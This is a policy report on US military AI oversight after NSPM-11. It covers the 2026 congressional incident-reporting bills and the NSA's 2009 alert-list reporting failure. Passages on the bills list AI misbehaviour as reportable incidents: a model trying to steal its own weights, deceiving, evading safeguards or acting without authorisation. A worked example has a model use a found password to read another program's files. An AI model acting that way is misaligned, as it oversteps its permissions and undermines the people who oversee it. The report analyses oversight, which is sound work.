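| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | 3 September | None |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary and director of the National Security Agency | 3 October | None beyond the general subject |
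| Standard methods for testing AI | Defence secretary, through the director of the National Security Agency, and director of national intelligence | 3 October | Must cover "sustainment" of high-security systems as well as initial testing |

The governance policy is the most likely place for a new rule on incidents. Its main author is the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems. But "reporting requirements" could mean either reports of failures or lists of AI uses and statements of compliance. The memorandum calls for as much consistency as is appropriate with the budget office's civilian policy. That would not settle which meaning applies, because the inventory that civilian agencies file has no field for incidents.

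NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish the governance policy, and the annex is secret by design. It calls for White House review of the risk strategy and the testing methods "prior to publication", but sets no date for publishing either. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished document is late or finished but withheld. The weapons directive is the easiest to check because the Department of Defense has published earlier versions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described its revision as still pending in late July, and the latest public version still seems to be from January 2023.

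Like the framework it replaced, NSPM-11 sets a deadline for reporting exceptions to its rules but not for reporting accidents. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head who makes an exception must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its model through civilian customers would therefore have to tell the government about the fault and wait for approval before repairing the military copy.

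The memorandum also orders defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging AI models and data across separate secure networks. An agency that receives a model would also receive its faults, but the memorandum doesn't require the supplying agency to pass on a record of the model's failures. A shared exchange would be a convenient place to keep that record.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

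The 2024 framework left AI in weapons to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public version, covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. Most of its safeguards apply before a weapon enters service. Weapons that select and engage targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some of these weapons, including supervised defences that protect crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attack. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode would probably be exempt.

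The public knows little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had undergone review or would in future. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Department as still "largely unforthcoming" almost three years later. If an autonomous weapon failed, outsiders could not tell whether senior officials had reviewed it or had judged it exempt.

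Much of the AI that helps the military use force is not obviously a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Whether it counts has mattered more since June 2026. Under the 2024 framework, targeting software that fell outside the directive could still qualify as high-impact, because its output would be a principal basis for decisions that put people's safety at risk. With the framework gone, such software may fall under neither set of rules until new ones appear. Just Security made a narrower proposal than CSIS, calling for tighter definitions in the existing directive and arguing that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

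Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after Trump signed the memorandum, warning that a rapid update to the directive could endanger American troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Department would do to limit the risk if the new directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Friendly-fire deaths like those of 2003 are an obvious example of that risk. NSPM-11 puts the directive on a yearly review cycle, which CSIS notes is explicitly meant to keep up with AI's changing capabilities. Reviewers could study the past year's failures each time if someone had collected them.

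### The people who would keep the records

The Department's AI office, the CDAO, leads its work on responsible AI. It was formed by merging four organisations and was operating by February 2022 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). In 2023 the Department planned a repository of AI failures so that developers could learn from each other's mistakes. There is no public sign that the repository went into use, and the Department has apparently never published anything from it. Legislators introduced bills in 2026 to set up an incident system by law, which suggests that they did not think the Department had a working one.

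In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the CDAO's work. It reports that officials counted 378 AI use cases across the Department as of February 2026. Such public totals are rare because the Department is exempt from the federal inventory. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in the same month the office that runs the responsible-AI program had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, or one for every 126 use cases. The staff do not review every system themselves, but three people would struggle to read incident reports from so many programs, let alone investigate them.

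The Department's working-level council on responsible AI, which should let its branches compare problems, had also stopped meeting. The gap lasted from late 2024 to August 2025, and the council still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the GAO findings. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Department told GAO that collaboration would have helped to solve problems they ran into during the gap. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting other branches' practices while building their own oversight structure. The Department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staff shortage.

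GAO also asked 10 parts of the Department about one AI use each. In three cases, the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Department's responsible-AI principles. Ten selected cases can't establish a rate for all 378. An unmonitored system could fail many times without anyone having an incident to report, which would be a bigger problem than a missing form.

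#### Operational testing

A separate office in the Department oversees weapons testing in realistic conditions and could catch some failures before troops encounter them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he also ended its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The office sent six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025, and its staffing has since partly recovered.

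GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its list. Staff took on more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They told GAO this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The end of one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

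GAO also found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Staff can read a classified test report only in an approved room on an approved system, so hiring more people with clearances would not fully solve the problem if they had nowhere to work.

#### The Maven evaluation

Maven, begun in 2017, is one of the Department's oldest AI programs. GAO describes it as a flagship project that detects and identifies objects in images and video and flags unusual activity for analysts. Commanders also use it for targeting. Inspectors general evaluated the program in February 2026, but their evaluation is classified.

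The inspectors' report on Maven, the best-known military AI program, may well be thorough, and cleared legislators should be able to read it, but everyone else knows only that it exists. By contrast, the public can learn from the GAO reports how many people oversee military AI. A short unclassified summary of the Maven report might have covered whether users can report errors, and whether anyone acts on them, without revealing what the system can or cannot see.

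### The case for speed and the case against

The administration argues that slow adoption is itself dangerous. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed AI, made agencies dependent on single suppliers and kept the best tools from troops. It says competitors meanwhile kept fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It expects AI to make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. It relies on the chain of command for accountability, with commanders and agency heads remaining answerable for lawful use at every level. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum is also meant to protect American systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

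This argument is partly persuasive when applied to the 2024 framework. A risk assessment, a realistic test, an independent evaluation and repeated reviews can take months, and a system that detects incoming drones might save lives if it were deployed sooner. However, the framework allowed waivers, so an agency with an urgent need could be exempted from its practices.

Critics see the change as a loss of protection. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law. NSPM-11 does forbid unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech. But it dropped the framework's protections for staff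 who report problems and its list of banned uses, and left other officials to decide what should replace them.

Most of this dispute is about checks before a system enters service. Incident reporting mainly comes afterwards and need not delay fielding. It is more valuable when testing is shorter, because more faults will then appear in use. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency can hardly do that for a model used by many units unless someone collects reports of its failures. GAO similarly treats responsible use as a way to let troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

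Relying on commanders' accountability has a weakness. Commanders can answer for failures they know about, but they may have good reasons to keep them quiet and no way of knowing that other units have seen the same problem. The administration could add a short, confidential incident report to its policy without weakening its argument for speed, but it would need more than three people to read the reports.

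### Britain and China

Britain published its main rules for military AI in November 2024, a few weeks after the American framework. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, binds the ministry's staff and the armed forces. It requires the ministry's ethical principles to be applied throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers in each major part of the ministry responsible for applying them. It covers AI across defence, whereas the American framework leaves weapons to a separate directive. JSP 936 does not bind the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which are outside the ministry.

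Outsiders can judge a British military AI program against JSP 936, which remains in place while the American rules are changing. JSP 936 did not create a public register of military AI incidents. After a fatal accident, the public would probably learn more from the ministry's older practice of publishing a summary of its inquiry, as it did for the Tornado. An error that killed nobody would be unlikely to lead to such an inquiry.

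Much less is public about China, whose armed forces work under separate rules from its civilian AI developers. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. In a position paper to the United Nations the same year, China called for human control over weapons and for governments to be prudent in military uses of AI. The paper sets out general principles and does not describe what a Chinese officer must do when a system fails.

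The Chinese armed forces do not appear to have published any procedure for reporting AI incidents, or any account of such an incident. They may still have a procedure, since a military can keep internal records for years without acknowledging them. NSPM-11 orders American intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI and how other countries govern it, and directs the State Department to share the findings with allies as appropriate. American officials may therefore know more about Chinese AI failures than the public does. The memorandum gives no evidence for its claim that competitors neglect human oversight, and readers cannot check the claim against anything China has published.

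## The 2026 bills for a Pentagon AI incident system

A president can revoke a policy like the 2024 framework at will, but only Congress could repeal a law requiring AI incidents to be recorded. Members of Congress proposed three such laws in 2026. A House subcommittee drafted a reporting program for the whole Department of Defense, and two Senate bills would require the department's AI suppliers to report incidents to it. None seems to have become law by early December 2026.

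### The House program

The House program is in the bill for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so legislators often attach proposals that would struggle to pass as separate bills. The program is section 1501 of the May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

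The draft defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions. It also counts near misses, in which the system behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

This definition would close several gaps in the mishap system. An AI agent that copies files from a program it has no authority to enter would count even if it damaged nothing. A model that escaped during a test would also count, because the incident program covers development and testing as well as operations. If an AI system recommended the wrong man as a target and a commander approved the strike, a unit might argue that the commander had caused the death. The near-miss clause would probably still apply, because the unit could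 hardly deny that the recommendation could have caused a death.

A "covered AI vulnerability" is a weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. No event has to occur for a weakness to qualify. A tester who found that an image-recognition system confused vehicles in snow could report the problem before anyone used the system in winter.

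The defence secretary would have to designate an official to run the program, but the draft doesn't specify an office. The CDAO is an obvious candidate, but its responsible-AI program is short of staff. The official would put reports into a standard form, look for recurring faults and issue alerts. The draft would require "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline.

The official would also decide whether each problem needed a response across the Department, within one program or only locally. For a Department-wide problem, the Department would need a written correction plan and would have to confirm that any fixes in it were in place before continuing to use the system. This requirement is the most useful provision in the draft because it could keep a known fault from lingering as the one in Mode 4 did. But an official under pressure to keep a system running could avoid it by labeling the problem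 as limited to one program.

#### Protection for people who report

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report incidents and vulnerabilities through a protected channel. The Department could not retaliate against someone who reported in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". The secretary would also have to set up procedures to protect classified information in these reports.

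The draft does not exempt special access programs, but it doesn't explicitly give the official a right to enter them. It calls for a mechanism to give "timely access" to logs, system data and model information. A program manager could still keep the official out unless the Department's own rules required access.

Congress would receive a report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, the main trends and the corrections made. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The draft does not require the Department to publish the report or to tell Congress about any particular incident. Congress could therefore learn of a serious failure in January many months later, and only as part of the total number of incidents.

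Two neighbouring sections would affect the number of incidents to report. Section 1512 would set a goal of putting new AI models on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find faults before the models are used. Section 1513 would have the Department update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and cover software that supports decisions about using force, including target development.

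### Gillibrand's contractor bill

Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, wrote a broader bill with shorter deadlines, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, restrict autonomous weapons and limit the Department's use of AI to analyse Americans within the United States. Section 5 would also require AI suppliers, through their contracts, to report incidents.

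The bill lists seven kinds of covered incident. Several concern a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| Covered incident | Deadline for the contractor's first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive AI information, systems or intellectual property | 72 hours |
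| A compromise of the hardware, software, cloud or data supply chain | 72 hours |
| Tampering with training data, instructions, safety filters, monitoring or updates | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a serious vulnerability, back door or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Materially concerning behaviour that the Department did not already know about, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action | 7 days |
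| Any other incident for which the defence secretary decides timely notice is necessary | None stated |

Most of these are security problems. Only the item on concerning behaviour clearly covers a model that fails without an attacker, and its examples are models that are too capable or disobedient. A model that repeatedly confused two people's names would qualify only if the error posed a "significant risk" to national security or to the Department's operations, staff or systems. The House definition would cover such ordinary errors more easily.

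The duty would apply to companies that supply a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the defence secretary has designated as significant for national security. The secretary could therefore narrow the system by designating few models. For companies that supply a designated model, the duty would cover incidents involving any AI model they have developed or host, not only the copy on a military network.

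Contractors would send their first reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The defence secretary would then pass them to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the chief information officer, the under secretary for acquisition, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and the head of Cyber Command. The secretary could also choose to share them with others. The list does not include an inspector general or the units using the model, which may need the warning most.

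The secretary would have to notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving a first report of an incident, or of the Department discovering one itself. The notice would have to describe the incident, the affected model, the suspected cause, the likely effect on missions and the Department's response, as far as these were known by then. The requirement does not include the intelligence committees, although several intelligence agencies are part of the Department.

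The bill also does not require any disclosure under section 5 that is inconsistent with the protection of classified information. The armed services committees can receive classified information, so this exception should not block a notice altogether. But the Department could cite it to omit details about an especially restricted program.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill is mainly about the suppliers' own security, according to Vincent's report in DefenseScoop. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the Department worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions, and it would give the Department 180 days to issue the regulations.

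The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, any suspected serious incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. This requirement could matter more than the deadlines for reporting individual incidents, because a company that had missed or played down a problem would have to certify its disclosures again a few months later.

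The deadlines resemble those in Gillibrand's earlier bill, with 72 hours for incidents such as stolen weights and seven days for vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. But the seven days start when a company discovers that the issue is material, so a company that spent a month deciding whether an odd behaviour mattered might still meet the deadline. Gillibrand's earlier bill makes such a delay harder, because its seven days also start if a reasonable person would consider the behaviour likely to be material.

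The $100 million threshold would exempt small firms, but it may also exclude important ones. A small company's targeting software could cause a fatal error even if its contract were worth far less than the threshold. In 2025 the Department signed contracts with four frontier AI companies for up to $200 million each. Whether all four would qualify depends on whether the regulations count a contract's maximum value or the money actually spent.

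### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The bill still included the AI incident program, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, but the program's wording may have changed since May.

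A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, by 50 to 46. The House then attached a disputed voter eligibility bill to the text it was sending to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass the voter eligibility bill.

By October the two chambers were trying to reconcile their versions. In the middle of that month, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate committee's text because the full Senate had not yet passed a bill. On 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to finish. No final text appears to be public as of early December. Congress has completed several recent defence acts in the second half of December, so the program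 could still become law this year.

Gillibrand's own bill has made less progress. She introduced *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4656 on 2 June, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. There is no public sign of a vote on it or on the October bill. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless negotiators add their contents to the defence act.

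Parts of the October bill may become law through the defence bill. Banks told Fox that he had worked on bipartisan language in the defence bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas filed a much weaker version in the House in June. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Department write security guidance for AI contractors but would not require them to follow it or to report anything. Negotiators who wanted a quick compromise could keep the guidance and drop the reporting requirement.

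Outside groups also see the defence act as the best opportunity. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on Congress to use the act to protect safety, ethics and the Department's legal obligations in military AI.

### A worked example: a model that exceeds its permissions

Suppose Gillibrand's bill is law, and a logistics unit asks a contractor's model on a classified network to find out why a shipment is late. The model finds another program's password in a shared folder and uses it to read that program's files. Nobody told it to, and the contractor had never warned the Department that it might.

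This is unauthorised autonomous action, so the contractor has seven days from discovering it to report. The secretary then has seven days from the report to notify the armed services committees, so the committees must hear by day 14 at the latest.

The deadline for reporting stolen model weights would be shorter. The contractor would have 72 hours to report the theft, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress, for a maximum of 10 days. The same deadline would apply if the model in the example had used the password to try to reach a system that held its own weights, because the bill treats that as attempted theft.

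All these deadlines count from when someone discovers the incident. If the model read the files in January and nobody noticed until June, the committees could learn of it in mid-June without anyone having missed a deadline.

A second occurrence might not be covered, because the bill covers concerning behaviour only when the contractor has not already disclosed it to the Department. After reporting that its model sometimes used passwords it came across, a contractor could argue that later cases were not new. The unit might report them as failures of access control instead, but Congress would want to know about repeated failures after a warning.

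### What a contractor can see on a classified network

The example assumes that the contractor finds out, which may be the hardest part. Anthropic could search its transcripts in 2026 because it held them. On a classified network, the Department or a cleared cloud company would normally hold the records, and the developer could read them only through employees with clearances and a need to know. A developer that only delivered a copy of its model might see nothing of what the model did afterwards.

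Gillibrand's bill would require a contractor to report what it knows but would not give it a right to more information. The Department would have to keep logs of its most consequential uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, but those logs would be for its own oversight and investigations. The House program's log-sharing mechanism could help a developer, though the draft does not say who would receive the logs. A developer with no access would never trigger the seven-day deadline, and Congress would depend on the Department to discover incidents itself.

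The Department is more likely than the developer to discover an incident on the Department's network, but it may not understand the cause. The developer would know if the model had behaved the same way for civilian customers, and might have tools to find out why. Sending a cleared engineer a short extract from the logs would often be enough to connect the incident to what the developer knows, without revealing the whole mission.

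Contractors' reports would probably be most useful for telling the military about incidents in civilian use. If Gillibrand's bill had been in force and had covered Anthropic, the company would have had until about 31 July 2026 to tell the Department about the three incidents it had found by 24 July. The armed services committees would have heard by 7 August, and the Department could have checked whether its own copies of the models might do the same. A contractor might still need approval under NSPM-11 before repairing the military version.

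None of the three proposals appears to provide for notifying other governments. Gillibrand's bill lets the secretary send reports to other federal agencies, and its definitions of an incident mention other countries only as adversaries. The House program calls for sharing lessons "as appropriate", so the Department could include allies but would not have to. In the October bill, as Vincent describes it, companies report to the Department. If the model in the example had entered an allied force's files on a shared network, the ally would learn of it only if officials separately decided to release the information.

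### Industry's objections

The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, set out the contractors' case against the House draft. It called the definitions "incredibly broad", noting that they go beyond cyber incidents to harms the draft does not define. It also expected the extra compliance work to affect how quickly the Department adopts AI, and thought companies might hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness could lead to a report.

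The complaint that the House definition is too broad is fair for vulnerabilities. Almost any language model has some "systemic issue" that could lead to unintended behaviour, since all of them sometimes produce false information. Without guidance, a cautious company might report everything and a less cautious one almost nothing. Gillibrand's bill handles this better because it gives the Department 90 days to publish examples of what to report. Narrowing the House definition, however, could exclude the harmless errors that give early warning.

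Wiley Rein also found that the protection for people who report is weaker than contractors might hope, because it bars retaliation only on the basis of the report "alone". The Department could still cancel a contract because of the fault that the report revealed. It needs that power, because otherwise a company could prevent the cancellation of a contract for a dangerous product by reporting the product's defects. The military's safety investigations offer a better model, because they protect a witness's statement without shielding the underlying facts. The House draft calls for "non-punitive" reporting but has no such rule, and Gillibrand's bill lists the contracting officer first among those who receive a report.

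Companies also worry about their trade secrets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to provisions in both chambers' bills that would presume broad government rights over whatever a contractor delivers. A company with this worry would probably also resist handing over model information after an incident. But the Chamber supports sharing information about cyber threats, and it asked Congress to extend a 2015 law on the practice, which expires in December 2026. It argued that attackers have to work harder when defenders pool what they know.

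The Senate sponsors have answered mainly by pointing to the danger of doing nothing. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving to deploy extremely powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", which could be catastrophic for national security. Banks argued that adversaries were working just as fast to steal American technology, and that the Department needed to know more about its suppliers to stop insider threats. Neither statement covers the cost of compliance, though the bill's $100 million threshold limits its requirements to companies that can afford the staff.

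### What happened with cyber incident reports

The Department has long collected reports on a similar problem, cyber incidents. In November 2022 GAO found that most of these reports were incomplete, and that the Department could not always show that the right leaders had heard about critical incidents. GAO attributed much of this to the lack of any organisation responsible for making sure that units reported properly.

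That finding is now four years old, and there appears to be no more recent public count of how many reports are complete. The Department accepted GAO's recommendations at the time, and in 2025 it reorganised the headquarters that defends its networks as the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. But responsibility still seems divided. Section 1502 of the House draft would order the Department to review its cybersecurity roles, remove "duplication, and fragmentation", and identify one official accountable for the security of its networks.

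The House AI program takes account of this experience by putting one official in charge from the start. Gillibrand's bill sends each report to at least six offices but makes none of them responsible for obtaining missing details. It does require contractors to send updates when they learn something important. They would need to do this often, because a report written within 72 hours will usually have gaps or errors, as Anthropic's July account did.

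Incomplete reports would be especially harmful to an incident system meant to find patterns. If half the reports omitted the model version, the official could not tell whether five units had the same fault or five different ones, or whom else to warn. The yearly totals for Congress would also be hard to interpret, because a fall in reported incidents could mean either that systems were safer or that units had stopped filling in the form.

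## How the NSA reported failures of its surveillance software

The 2026 bills would rely on officials and contractors to describe their own systems accurately. In January 2009 a secret US court learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been giving it inaccurate descriptions of an automated system for more than two years. The agency said nobody had meant to deceive the court. The system was simple matching software, not AI, but the government later declassified most of the papers, so there is an unusually full public record of how an intelligence agency reported a software failure.

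### The alert list

From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance in secret, let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, so the court attached conditions. The NSA could use a number to search the records only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with particular terrorist groups. Analysts could then trace the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further.

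The alert list was used before any such search. Every day, software compared incoming call records with a list of phone numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts and alerted them to matches. If a listed number had already met the legal standard, the software also traced its contacts automatically. Otherwise, analysts received only the alert and could consider whether the number met the standard.

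In August 2006 the NSA told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and it gave similar descriptions in all its later reports. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) shows that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list on 15 January 2009 had met the standard. The totals in the NSA's reports were also wrong. In December 2008 it reported 27,090 numbers on the list, but staff had taken that figure from a separate table of approved numbers, so it could not have shown the court that most of the list was unapproved.

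The NSA blamed a misunderstanding of the phrase "archived data" in the court's orders, which restricted access to such data. Staff took the phrase to mean records already stored in the agency's main database. The NSA checked incoming records against the alert list as they arrived, so staff thought the restriction did not apply. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records.

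The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, traces the false description to a single draft that an NSA lawyer wrote in August 2006. The lawyer asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operations side noticed that the draft left out part of the list, but assumed the lawyers' account was legally correct. Nobody revisited the description after that.

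### How the fault came to light

Justice Department lawyers found the problem on 9 January 2009, when they asked about the alert list during a briefing at the NSA. They e-mailed follow-up questions the same day, received answers on 14 January and notified the court on 15 January. Justice Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions without anyone raising the issue.

The NSA's overseers had come close to finding the problem. In April 2006 its inspector general suggested that the court's order spell out how the alert process worked, but the operations staff did not act on the suggestion. They later told him that the listed numbers were approved, so his office focused on searches of the stored records. In January 2008 the agency cancelled its monthly oversight meetings as no longer necessary. That month it also began showing analysts the American numbers in the alerts,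 which the software had previously hidden.

Alexander's declaration lists about a dozen employees who knew, or may have known, that the list included unapproved numbers. At least five were on the distribution list for the inaccurate court reports, though he cautioned that they had not necessarily read them. He wrote that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. An honest employee could have approved a false report because checking it properly required knowledge spread among engineers, analysts and lawyers.

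The first repair also failed. Engineers tried to replace the alert list with one containing only approved numbers, but they loaded the wrong list. According to the NSA (2009), that list included about 600 American numbers that the agency's lawyers had not reviewed, although the rules required it, and 46 of these set off alerts. The NSA shut the process down on 24 January.

### What Judge Walton ordered

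On 28 January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded to be told who in the executive branch had known about the unapproved numbers. Walton also asked why the overseers had missed them and whether he should punish anyone. The Justice Department replied that he need not take further action. It said that the government had reported itself and begun repairs, and that the NSA had checked the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the records and found that none came from tracing the contacts of an unapproved number.

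Walton was not persuaded, partly because there were problems beyond the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the legal standard. They did not realise which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two other analysts then made the same kind of mistake with 280 numbers. On 18 February 2009, while the court was considering the case, the agency found that another tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006. Walton concluded that no one inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was following the rules.

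Walton's order of 2 March let the NSA keep collecting records but required analysts to get the court's approval for each search. They could search without approval if there was an imminent threat to someone's life, but the government then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, the NSA had to complete a review of the whole system and swear that it had tested its repairs successfully. The government also had to justify the program's value. Walton was unimpressed that it had cited only three preliminary FBI investigations in almost three years.

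The NSA finished its review in June 2009. Staff checked 248 sub-components against 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. One was a database of call records that the compliance office had never audited because it did not know the database existed. The NSA attributed the problems mainly to a lack of shared understanding among its operational, technical, legal and oversight staff.

A similar review would help with only some AI incidents. It could show what data a model can reach and who receives its output, which is where the 2009 faults lay, but not why a language model gave a particular wrong answer. Walton's sequence of restricting a system, testing the repair and only then restoring access would suit AI well. He could impose it because the NSA needed his court's permission to continue the program, and the court had to renew that permission about every 90 days, according to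 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of court records. Few military or intelligence AI systems need any outside body's permission to operate.

### Who heard, and when

| Date | Who learned of the alert-list fault |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2009 | Justice Department lawyers |
| 15 January 2009 | The surveillance court |
| After 15 January 2009 | The NSA's inspector general |
| 23 January 2009 | The FBI's general counsel |
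| 30 January 2009 | The director of national intelligence |
| 10 February 2009 | The under secretary of defense for intelligence |
| Mid-February 2009 or later | The Intelligence Oversight Board |
| 5 March 2009 | Congress, which received the court papers |
| 10 September 2013 | The public |

The date Congress was notified comes from stamps on the released pages, and legislators may have heard informally before then. They may also have received an incomplete account of a related problem. Walton had ordered a check of a similar program for internet records, and emptywheel (2014), a national security blog, concluded from the released documents that the NSA told Congress about only one of several improper practices in that program.

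The public did not see the papers until four and a half years after Walton's order. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, declassified them three months after the first leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, while civil liberties groups were suing for their release. Clapper had known about the fault longer than most, because he was the under secretary of defense for intelligence in February 2009. The government redacted names, some targets and some tools, but the released papers still explain the failure clearly. The government could probably have published a similar version years earlier.

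### The leaked audit

Snowden's documents also included an internal NSA audit dated May 2012. Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, reported that it counted 2,776 incidents of unauthorised collection, storage, access to or distribution of legally protected communications in the preceding 12 months. The audit sorted them by the legal authority involved, by type, and by cause, such as an operator's mistake or a system error.

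Most incidents were unintended. The most serious, according to MaltaToday's *NSA broke privacy rules, leaked audit finds*, included a violation of a court order and unauthorised use of data about more than 3,000 Americans and green-card holders. Others were as minor as a typing error. The total also changed for reasons unrelated to how careful the agency was. For example, if the NSA was lawfully tracking a foreigner's mobile phone and its owner flew to the United States, continuing to track it could count as an incident. The NSA thought a rise in such cases in early 2012 might have been caused by Chinese targets visiting relatives for the lunar new year.

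John DeLong, the NSA's compliance director, compared the total with about 20 million queries a month. East Idaho News' *NSA Downplays Privacy Breeches, Responds to “Post” Report* quotes him as saying that the error rate was in "parts per million". That is consistent with the figures, since 2,776 incidents a year is about 231 a month, or roughly 12 for every million queries. But not every incident was a query, and a single incident could affect thousands of people. The alert list might have counted as one incident, although it involved improper comparisons every day for more than two years.

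The audit covered only facilities in the Washington area, and only incidents that someone had noticed and decided to record. An earlier case shows how a large error could go unreported. In 2008 a programming fault confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from Washington. The Week's *The NSA has broken privacy rules thousands of times* reports that the agency decided it did not need to report this, and that the internal review describing it never went to the oversight staff.

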